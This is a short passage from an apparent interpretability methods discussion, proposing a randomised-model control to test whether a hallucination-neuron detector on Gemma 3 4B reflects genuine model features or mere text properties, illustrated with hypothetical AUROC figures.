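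To test hallucination neurons this way, an experimenter could run the questions and the trained model's answers through a randomised copy of Gemma 3 4B, keep the original labels, and repeat the L1 selection. Suppose a detector using nine neurons from the random copy had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.81 for the trained model. Most of the original detector's success would then come from properties of the text, such as topic or answer length. The detector would still work, but there would be much less reason to call its inputs hallucination neurons.
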